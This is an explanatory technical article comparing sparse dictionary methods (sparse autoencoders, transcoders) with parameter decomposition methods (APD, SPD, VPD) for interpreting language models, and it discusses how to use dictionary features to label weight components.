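# Combining Sparse Dictionaries with Parameter Decomposition in Interpretability Research

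## Two ways to take a network apart: dictionaries and weight components

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, the numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers therefore look for ways to split a network into parts that they can study one at a time.

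Sparse dictionaries split a network's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text, whereas parameter decomposition splits its weights, the fixed numbers it uses to compute them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did much of the work of scaling sparse dictionaries to large models. A small group of researchers began developing parameter decomposition at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and continued at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Some researchers now want to use the two methods together, and whether that makes sense depends on what each one splits and what it requires of the pieces.

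### Activations, weights and the residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules. The attention module moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the activation after layer $\ell$ is

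$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the shared channel through which the modules exchange information. The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which behaves almost like a constant factor once the input is fixed.

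The weights are in the modules. An MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ takes in the residual stream, $\sigma$ acts on each resulting coordinate separately, and $W_2$ turns the result into an update. An attention module has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. All of these matrices are the same for every token, while the activations change from token to token.

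The neurons, which are the coordinates between $W_1$ and $W_2$, are the obvious first candidates for parts. If a neuron had large values on the word "blue" and stayed near zero elsewhere, and manually raising it pushed the output towards blue things, a researcher could fairly call it the blue neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, because no operation there singles out the coordinate axes.

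The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network stores each concept as a direction, it can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, and each neuron then takes part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models. They cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has more than enough neurons, and note that dictionary methods return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

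### Dictionaries of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, and researchers train it on activations that they have recorded at one place in the model. The best-known case is Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For an activation $x$, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a number for each of $F$ dictionary features,

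$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features' directions $d_i$, as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction. The penalty uses the size of the activations rather than the number of active features, because that number has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty without switching off any features, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long. The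 penalty also reduces the activations of features that are clearly present, a defect known as shrinkage. This is one reason why many later SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep a set number of the largest activations.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. One of these responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the training data contained only text. An SAE learns a direction for each feature but doesn't label it, so researchers, or a language model they use, infer what the feature stands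 for from the passages on which it fires most strongly.

A list of active features shows what a layer holds at a given moment, but not how the network got from one layer's features to the next. Transcoders are meant to capture this step by imitating the input-output behaviour of an MLP, whereas SAEs reconstruct activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A transcoder takes the activation that enters the MLP and is trained to predict the activation that leaves it, using a wide, sparse hidden layer like an SAE's.

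*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual procedure for tracing a prediction with transcoders. For a given prompt, the researcher replaces every MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. The patched model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. If the researcher also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, everything left is linear, so the effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation times a weight between the two. These effects form an attribution graph, a network of nodes and arrows that traces a prediction back through features to the prompt's tokens.

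Networks often spread one job over several MLPs, and ordinary transcoders show this as a chain of near-identical features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, with a separate write direction for each. The MLP output at layer $\ell$ is approximately $\sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,z_k$, where $z_k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$ and $D_{k\to\ell}$ holds their write directions into layer $\ell$. The resulting graphs are shorter but still incomplete. One recent variant, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), allows 360 active features per token without fixing how many belong to each layer. Over 100 prompts it reached a replacement score of 0.617, where 1 would mean that all influence on the output ran through features rather than error terms. A fixed allotment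 for each layer scored 0.577.

One limitation is that the procedure freezes the attention patterns and does not explain them. The other is that a transcoder's directions are fitted to the MLP's behaviour, and the fit does not include the MLP's own weight matrices. Goodfire complains that dictionary methods in general reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and much less about the computations.

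### Writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces

Parameter decomposition begins with the weights. Take one weight matrix $W$, which receives an activation $x$ and returns $Wx$, and write it as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each term is a weight component, which Goodfire calls a subcomponent. It maps an activation $x$ to $u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$. The dot product $v_c \cdot x$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ the activation contains, and the component adds that much of $u_c$ to the output. So $v_c$ is the component's read direction and $u_c$ its write direction. If $x$ is orthogonal to $v_c$, the component adds nothing to the output.

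The singular value decomposition already writes any matrix as such a sum, with no more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition allows more terms because, if the network computes with concepts in superposition, one matrix may carry more separate operations than it has columns. Superposition is also the reason dictionaries have more entries than dimensions.

Because of this freedom, the matrix alone no longer determines its components. For example, a two-by-two matrix that multiplies every vector by 1.5 equals the sum of two components, one along each axis. It also equals the sum of three components whose read directions lie 120 degrees apart, each writing back along the direction it reads. Choosing between these sums requires knowing which activations the network feeds into the matrix and what the later layers do with the result.

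The choice rests on the idea that a network does not need all of its weights for every input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of weights that encode "Paris is the capital of France". Deleting that knowledge should not hurt the output on a prompt unrelated to France. A good component is one that the network needs on only a few inputs.

The method expresses this need as a causal importance $g_{t,c}$, a number between 0 and 1 for component $c$ on token $t$. A value of 0 means the component can be removed on that token, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. A value of 1 means it has to stay. Measuring these numbers by experiment would take far too many runs, so a second network learns to predict them while the components are still in training. Causal importance differs from the strength of a component's response. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting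 Language Model Parameters* that a component can react strongly to an activation and still be unimportant if later parts of the network cancel its effect.

### What VPD asks of the components

That paper introduced the current version of the method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). The abbreviation is not APD because an earlier method already used it. VPD imposes four requirements.

The components must be parameter-faithful, meaning they sum to the original weights. VPD guarantees this by counting the leftover matrix $\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$ as one more piece. The leftover always has a causal importance of 0, so the model must be able to run without it. A loss term keeps it small.

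They must be minimal: as few as possible should matter on any one token. For a batch of $N$ tokens, and with $c$ running over the components of all the matrices, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}, \qquad p>0.$$

On its own, this term would push every importance to zero. Mechanistic faithfulness counteracts this by requiring every subset of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output. To test this, training multiplies each component by a mask $m_{t,c}$ from the interval $[g_{t,c}, 1]$. A component with importance 1 stays whole, one with importance 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can keep any amount from none to all. The masked components form new weight matrices. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the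 original and masked models' next-token predictions.

Removing all the unimportant components at once and checking the output a single time would be far easier, but it can miss components that matter. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary, even though removing either one alone would damage the output. VPD's masks include the cases where only one of the two is removed, so VPD has to mark both as important.

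There are infinitely many masks, so training uses a sample. It draws some uniformly at random from the permitted interval and finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to make the output worse. The "adversarial" in the name refers to the masks found by gradient ascent.

Lastly, the components must be simple. Rank one is already a strong limit, but it leaves a gap. If two unrelated components happen to share a write direction, their sum is again a rank-one matrix, and training could merge them at no cost. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty on how often a component matters:

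$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{t'} g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big).$$

For example, two components that each have an importance of 1 on a separate set of 100 tokens have a combined frequency penalty of about 1,332 before the division by $N$. One merged component that covers all 200 tokens has a frequency penalty of about 1,530. The minimality penalty is 200 in either case, so only the frequency term favours keeping the components apart. The frequency term does not always prevent merging. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components served two unrelated computations, one when the activation lined up with the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way, and they say they are not confident that their choice of penalty is the best one.

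The whole objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

### How the method got here

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, proposed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of equally long vectors, called components, that add up to it. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, keeps the few with the highest scores, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. A further penalty favours components that touch few layers and have low rank. The group tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms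 they already knew: one that stored features in superposition, one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread each function over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three, up to a small error.

APD was unlikely to scale further because each component took as much memory as the whole network. To use as many components as VPD later did on a language model, APD would have had to store about a trillion numbers, while rank-one components need at most about 150 million. APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings. In particular, it required choosing in advance how many components each input should use, which nobody knows for a real model. It also relied on gradient estimates of importance, which are often poor.

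*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems with a method called SPD, which replaces the full-length vectors with rank-one pieces of single matrices. SPD drops the gradient estimates and the preset count, and instead uses the learned causal importance together with random masks drawn from $[g, 1]$. It recovered the right mechanisms in APD's three toy networks and in two harder ones where APD had struggled. However, an APD component could span several layers, while an SPD component is confined to one matrix, so SPD splits a mechanism that crosses layers into pieces that someone has to group afterwards.

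SPD had been shown to work only on toy networks, although other researchers had tried it on a single layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Random masks are also a weak test when there are thousands of components. Each unneeded component gets a random strength, so many of the resulting errors average out, and training may never sample a damaging combination. VPD, which Goodfire published in May 2026, added the adversarial masks for this reason. It also added the frequency penalty and moved from toy networks to a language model. VPD included an explicit procedure for grouping fragments into larger components, but Goodfire's researchers rarely used it because they could usually make sense of individual fragments.

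### How large a model VPD has handled

Goodfire trained the small model for this purpose on part of The Pile, a public text collection. It has four layers, 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The decomposition covers its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. VPD started with 38,912 components. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. An average token needed 205 of these, or about 2%.

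| Layer | Components available | In use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The number of components VPD kept varies a good deal between matrices. In layer 1, it kept only 15 for the query matrix, 48 for the key matrix, 97 for the output matrix and 226 for the value matrix. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768. VPD had on average about 1,600 components available per matrix, about twice that limit, and used around 415. On average, then, it did not use the extra room for superposition, although individual matrices may have needed it.

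The number of components in use does not seem to depend on how many VPD is given. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it half, one, two and four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use each time, whereas the counts for transcoders grew roughly in step with dictionary size. They report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed. For this test they used a slightly different count, which included any component active at least once in a million tokens.

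How well the components can replace the model depends on how they are run. The original model has a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71 on held-out text. With all the components at full strength and the leftover removed, the error is 2.72. With random masks it is 2.84, and with only the roughly 205 components that a token needs it is 2.94. The last two increases are substantial, since the original model had already reached 2.84 after 27% of its training compute and 2.94 after about 12%.

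Adversarial masks do more harm. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions bore no relation to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they concede that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps. For this model, VPD meets its own standard of mechanistic faithfulness only when the adversarial search is fairly weak.

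In the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the group called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a VPD decomposition of a model larger than the 67-million-parameter network used in that paper. A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the same network.

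Related methods have been applied to larger models, but with looser requirements. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) learns a dictionary alongside the components, and its largest model is Qwen-3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. But it decomposes only one matrix in each of three models, with up to 36,864 components per matrix, and omits VPD's losses for parameter faithfulness and robustness to ablation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* rewrites a matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros. It covers all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the twelve-layer GPT-2 small, which is more of a real model than VPD has covered, as well as single matrices in Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. However, its sparsity is in the entries of the two factors, rather than in the number of components each token needs, as in VPD.

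## Why some researchers see rivals and others see complements

Sparse dictionary learning and parameter decomposition look similar as optimisation problems. Each reconstructs its target from a large set of learned components and penalises using many of them at once. Lee Sharkey, who did early work on sparse autoencoders, acknowledged the parallel in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. For him, the important difference was that weights do the computing, while activations are only the results.

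Sharkey and his colleagues Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who developed parameter decomposition together, credit dictionaries with advances in describing what networks represent. But they offer parameter decomposition as a better way to explain how a network computes. Cao and colleagues also distinguish computations from their results, but conclude that an explanation needs both.

### The case against dictionaries

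Part of the argument comes from Apollo Research's post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help describe the statistical pattern of the vectors at one layer, while features of the model are used in the network's computations. The post claims that studying one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations.

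Suppose a layer holds the colour and shape of an object, which is red or blue and either a square or a circle. Four dictionary features could stand for the four combinations, such as "red square", or for red, blue, square and circle separately. Each object needs only one active feature if the features stand for combinations, but two if they stand for separate properties. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations, even if every later layer handles colour and shape separately. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, in every pairing, the penalty would favour the separate properties, because they would need six active features instead of nine. The penalty does not depend on what the later layers do in either case.

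In the discussion under *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, readers suggested testing a feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The post's authors replied that this gives some evidence of a causal effect but can't distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to one. They granted that they had no knockdown argument, which is why the title says "may be". Transcoders use more of the network's structure than SAEs, but the authors agreed that ordinary transcoders have similar problems.

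Bushnaq and colleagues also object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the MLP it replaces. Its hidden layer is much wider and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can carry out computations that the original layer could not, and it may match the MLP's outputs in a different way. Any combination of weight components, by contrast, is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had. Because of this mismatch, a researcher who has found a transcoder feature doesn't know which weights to edit and can't easily predict whether the explanation will hold on a different kind of text.

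Weight components don't yet fully explain a model either. Bushnaq and colleagues trace predictions through them with attribution graphs, as others do with transcoders, and point out that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone. The graph records how strongly one component influenced another, but not the function that connects them.

Dictionaries are also prone to feature splitting, in which several narrow features tend to replace one broad one as the dictionary grows. When Apollo Research announced APD, the first parameter decomposition method, one of its developers gave a reader the example of a layer that applies a linear transformation in $d$ dimensions. A transcoder would find ever sparser approximations to the layer as the dictionary grew, without limit. APD should find a single $d$-dimensional component however many components it had available, because a larger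 set of narrower ones would no longer sum to the original weights. The developer expected this but had no experiment to support it.

Attention is also a problem for dictionaries. Sharkey told Filan that he had worked on decomposing attention by adding SAEs or transcoders and found the results conceptually unsatisfying. VPD treats attention matrices like any others. An attention module divides its work among several parallel units called heads, and in layer 1 of Goodfire's small model, none of the query or key components identified with VPD sat entirely in one head. Researchers who study heads one at a time would miss computations that spread across them.

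Sharkey's most ambitious claim is that features are not the basic units of computation. If they were, he argued, there should be no further structure linking them, yet the SAE features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen all have somewhat similar directions. He suspects that their directions are similar because later layers apply the same "German" computation to all three. On this view, researchers should study the computation and derive the geometry from it. He admitted that weight components might have a geometry of their own, in which case the same problem would apply to them.

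He would therefore define a feature as "something that uses one parameter component". Saying that a network has a cat feature would then mean that one of its components recognises cats. This definition is more definite than "an interpretable direction", but it depends on having a good decomposition.

### The case for using both

Cao and colleagues accept that a dictionary feature reveals little about computation. It shows that some information is present in an activation, but not which weights wrote it there or which weights read it later. They see the opposite gap in parameter decomposition, which identifies a weight component's matrix, read direction and write direction, but not what the directions mean. In Goodfire's small model, the read direction of a component that reads from the residual stream is 768 unlabelled numbers. A dictionary for the same activations provides directions that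 researchers have already labelled.

Goodfire labels its components without a dictionary. For each component, Bushnaq and colleagues collected up to 30 passages on which its causal importance exceeded 0.1, along with statistics on the tokens that the model read and predicted there. A language model then wrote a label of about eight words. Researchers label dictionary features from much the same evidence.

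A label of this kind describes when a component matters, which may not be enough to explain what it does. Some of the labels are clear, such as "closing parentheses and brackets in code and math" for one component of an output matrix. Another component of that matrix was labeled "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". One query component is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key component on 99.8%, so a list of passages where they matter gives almost no information about them. Goodfire worked out their role from the weights. The pair interacts strongly when two tokens are close together, and removing the query component greatly reduces attention to recent tokens. Dictionary labels therefore aren't the only way to interpret a component when its passages are uninformative, although analyzing the weights took a separate investigation.

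Readers of Apollo Research's post also defended activations. One pointed out that the same weights might be safe on one problem and unsafe on another. If a network separates A from B, someone who doesn't know what A and B are can't tell from its weights whether it is safe. This is an argument against reading the weights alone, which no current method does. APD and VPD both run the network on data, and Sharkey accepts that a decomposition depends on the inputs used to find it.

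Another reader argued that the value of an SAE lies in giving people concepts they can understand. If an SAE found "red square" in a network that handled red and square separately, its user would still know which concepts were present. The reader was not sure that SAEs do even this. But the argument would still hold if Apollo Research were right about features of the activations, because it requires only that a dictionary show people which concepts are present.

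### One matrix, many splits

Cao and colleagues' other argument is that weights have too many decompositions, and that activations can help to choose among them. The problem exists even without more components than dimensions. For any angle $\theta$, the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=r_1r_1^\top+r_2r_2^\top,\qquad r_1=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix},\quad r_2=\begin{pmatrix}-\sin\theta\\ \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

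At $\theta=0$ the pieces lie along the two axes. Given the input $(2,0)$, the first piece returns $(2,0)$ and the second returns $(0,0)$. At $\theta=45°$ the first piece returns $(1,1)$ and the second returns $(1,-1)$. These still sum to $(2,0)$, but now both pieces are needed. If all inputs lie along the axes, the axis-aligned split needs one piece per input and the 45-degree split needs two. The reverse is true if all inputs lie along the diagonals.

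If the inputs are spread over the whole plane, almost every input needs both pieces whatever the angle, so there is no reason to split the matrix. Sharkey expects something like this in networks trained on group multiplication or modular addition, where every mechanism may be active on every input. APD would then return the original network, which he says he is willing to accept.

The matrix is the same in all these cases, so something else has to determine how to split it. A dictionary fitted to inputs along the axes would find the axes as its features, and a researcher could align the weight components with them. This is the core of Cao and colleagues' argument.

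VPD can select the same split without a dictionary. Its minimality penalty counts the components that matter on each token, so the penalty is 1 per token for the axis-aligned split and 2 for the rotated one. VPD runs the network on data to test which pieces the final output needs, without searching for directions in the activations. This test also provides information that a dictionary lacks. If the later layers ignored the second coordinate, VPD would mark the second piece as unnecessary on every input, while a dictionary would still have a feature for it.

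Cao and colleagues' reply is practical. In a deep model, the final output is far from the matrix under study, and Goodfire has demonstrated VPD on only four layers. A method that also has to reproduce the matrix's own output gets a more direct training signal.

The two methods differ more sharply when there are more input directions than dimensions. Filan mentioned the known case in which SAE features for the days of the week form a circle. If seven vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle and pass through the identity matrix, a transcoder can give each day its own feature and reconstruct every output with one active feature. VPD can't do the same with seven components, because a component that reproduces Monday's vector on its own also responds to Tuesday's, and VPD's masks may leave any unneeded component switched on. With all seven switched on, each output would be 3.5 times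 its correct length. VPD would do better with two components, and then at least five of the seven days would need both. Bushnaq and colleagues use a more general version of this argument to explain why VPD should not split features.

A transcoder's seven features identify which day a token refers to. The two components show that this matrix treats all the days alike and passes the whole circle through. The example is invented, but it shows how the two methods can find different numbers of parts and both be accurate.

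In practice, the outputs leave much of the choice open, though the reply in defense of VPD depends on them settling it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD from different random starting points and compared the components by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. On average, a component's closest match in another run had a similarity of 0.52 for the read direction, 0.48 for the write direction and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix. Untrained components scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance. But ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders 0.61 under their usual training, and 0.44 and 0.35 when trained on the final output, as VPD is.

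Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, and they value faithfulness over agreement between runs. Sharkey is undecided on whether a natural network has a single true decomposition. The low agreement supports Cao and colleagues' view that weights and outputs leave room for a further constraint, but it doesn't show that activations supply the right constraint, because the transcoders may agree with each other by picking up the same patterns in the data.

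### Goodfire's comparison with transcoders

The most direct evidence for rivalry comes from an experiment on Goodfire's small model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with the weight components that VPD marks as important or with transcoders (per-layer or cross-layer), and measured how much prediction error rose. Active parts were hard to count fairly because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, while VPD needs components from two matrices for each MLP. The researchers therefore counted parts per module, parts per MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD increased error less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity on all three counts.

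However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each MLP's own output. When Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD no longer did better. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the error by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The authors then varied the test by training per-layer transcoders in three ways. In the first two, transcoders replace several MLPs, and the later ones receive either the model's original activations or activations that already contain the earlier transcoders' errors. In the third, a transcoder replaces one MLP at a time. The table gives the rise in error for each of these and for VPD.

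| Replacement for the MLPs | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on original activations |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors included |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

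A transcoder that really copied its MLP would do about equally well in all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. They regard VPD's higher error in some tests as a drawback that comes with faithfulness.

The large failures are good evidence that these transcoders had learned something other than the MLPs' own functions. VPD's stability is harder to interpret because its training switches random subsets of components partly off, in random subsets of the matrices, which covers conditions much like all three tests. None of the transcoders trained on such a mixture, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of keeping the original architecture from the benefit of more varied training. It also left out transcoders with the usual training objective. If the result holds for larger models, it is a reason to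 trace circuits through weight components instead of transcoders trained on the final output. It has no bearing on SAEs used only to describe activations.

The claim about interpretability rests on the intruder test. A language model is given several passages on which a component is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's scores improved much more when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored causal importances of 0.1 or less. With that threshold, VPD components scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

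The threshold is defensible, because leaving out components with such low importance raises the model's error only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the result depends on it, which means that VPD's raw list of needed components includes many weak and less coherent entries. The result may also not carry over to other models. When Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, its intruder score was 0.20, no better than guessing. A tie on one small model doesn't show that VPD components are reliably as readable as dictionary features, which would leave researchers with much less need of a dictionary to label them.

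The remaining evidence is that VPD uses about the same number of components as its capacity grows, while transcoders use more features. To check that the growing transcoders were splitting features, Bushnaq and colleagues compared write directions between runs of different sizes and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run.

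The flat count is strong evidence against splitting, at least for this model. The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because VPD runs differ so much from one another and a component with no match in the other run also counts as unsplit. VPD seems to produce a similar number of components each time, but not the same ones. The flat count shows that VPD's component count is less arbitrary than a transcoder's, but a researcher may still want the narrower categories that a large dictionary provides.

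### What would make dictionaries unnecessary

Critics of dictionaries say that SAEs find features of the activations, that transcoders compute differently from the MLPs they replace, and that both split features as they grow. If they are right on every point, transcoder graphs are poor guides to a network's mechanisms, and researchers who want to understand mechanisms should prefer weight components. But someone who only wants to know whether an activation carries a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge would lose little, because that question is about the activation's content.

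Sharkey doesn't claim that his definition of a feature holds in general. If every feature worth naming were the use of one component, a full list of components would already include every feature, along with the matrix responsible for it, and a separate dictionary would be redundant even for describing activations. But he told Filan that the correspondence between features and components is not an exact duality, and that some components are better thought of as steps in an algorithm. One of his examples is a toy network that compresses its input into a few dimensions, rotates the result and expands it again. APD should return the rotation as a single component that every input uses, and no particular feature corresponds to it. The days-of-the-week example instead has more features than components, with seven features and two components.

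VPD also leaves out some of what an activation contains. It doesn't normally train on reproducing hidden activations, and Bushnaq and colleagues defend this by arguing that perfect reproduction would include material that doesn't affect the output. That is sensible for finding mechanisms. But if an activation contains information that the model doesn't use in the current prediction, VPD can give every component involved an importance of 0, while a dictionary may still have an active feature for it. The dictionary would still be useful to a researcher who wants to know what information the activations contain, whether or not the model uses it.

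## Using dictionary features to name what weight components read and write

Goodfire labels weight components by having a language model study passages on which each component has high causal importance. Bushnaq and colleagues rechecked some of these labels while tracing predictions through their small model, and found several that were incomplete or fitted badly. Two query components in layer 1 matter mainly on the tokens just after the first token of a text, and an MLP component in layer 2 matters when the model is about to predict a pronoun such as "her". The labels of all three leave this out. The label of one value component in layer 3 ties it to LaTeX mathematics, but the component also responds to words like "Appendix" and "proof". The researchers could not interpret one output component themselves. It seems to matter between some opening and closing marks, but they could not tell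 which ones. They came across these cases by chance, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

Part of the problem is that the passages where a component is important depend on other components as well as on its own response. For example, one query component in layer 1 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, and rarely after "she" or "they". A query component affects the output only through key components that it lines up with, and this one lines up with key components that respond to "it" and "there". Its label, which mentions existence and state verbs, covers only the component's own response.

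### Read effects and write effects

With a dictionary, a researcher can ask more specific questions. Which features of the activation make the network need this component, and which features change when the component is gone? Cao and colleagues define a quantity for each. Suppose one dictionary describes the activation $x_t$ before the matrix and another describes the activation $y_t$ after it. The read effect of upstream feature $i$ on component $c$ is the drop in the component's causal importance when the feature is removed:

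$$\text{read}_{i,c}(t) = g_{t,c} - g_{t,c}\big|_{f_i(x_t)\,\leftarrow\,0}.$$

The write effect of component $c$ on downstream feature $j$ is the drop in the feature's activation when the component is removed and all other components stay as they are:

$$\text{write}_{j,c}(t) = f_j(y_t) - f_j(y_t)\big|_{g_{t,c}\,\leftarrow\,0}.$$

To name a trained component, a researcher collects tokens on which it matters. On each token, the researcher subtracts the active upstream features one at a time and recomputes the component's importance. The researcher then removes the component and runs the downstream dictionary's encoder on the remaining activation to see which features change. The name takes the form "reads X, writes Y", where X and Y are the existing labels of the upstream and downstream features that show the largest average effects.

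Cao and colleagues proposed these effects as an ideal training target but gave up on computing them, because training would need interventions on every feature-component pair at every step. Naming components after training takes much less computation. Removing one component shows its effect on every downstream feature at once, so each component needs only one removal per batch of text.

The formula for the read effect is hard to apply to VPD because VPD's importance network takes in the activations of all layers and tokens together. If the researcher subtracts a feature at one layer, the network may still detect it in the activations of earlier layers and leave the importance unchanged. The formula also removes the feature only on the token where the component acts. For the query component that needs an earlier "it", the researcher would have to remove features on earlier tokens as well.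 A simpler substitute is the change in the component's response $v_c\cdot x_t$. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation, so the response falls by $f_i\,(v_c\cdot d_i)$. This needs no importance network, but it does not measure whether the response affects the output.

The write effect has a cheap approximation too. The component adds $g_{t,c}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c$ to the output, and a downstream feature detects its concept by taking the dot product with its encoder direction $e_j$. So the effect is roughly

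$$\text{write}_{j,c} \approx (e_j\cdot u_c)\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[g_{t,c}\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\big],$$

where the average runs over tokens on which feature $j$ is active. One pass through the text gives the averages, and one matrix multiplication gives all the overlaps.

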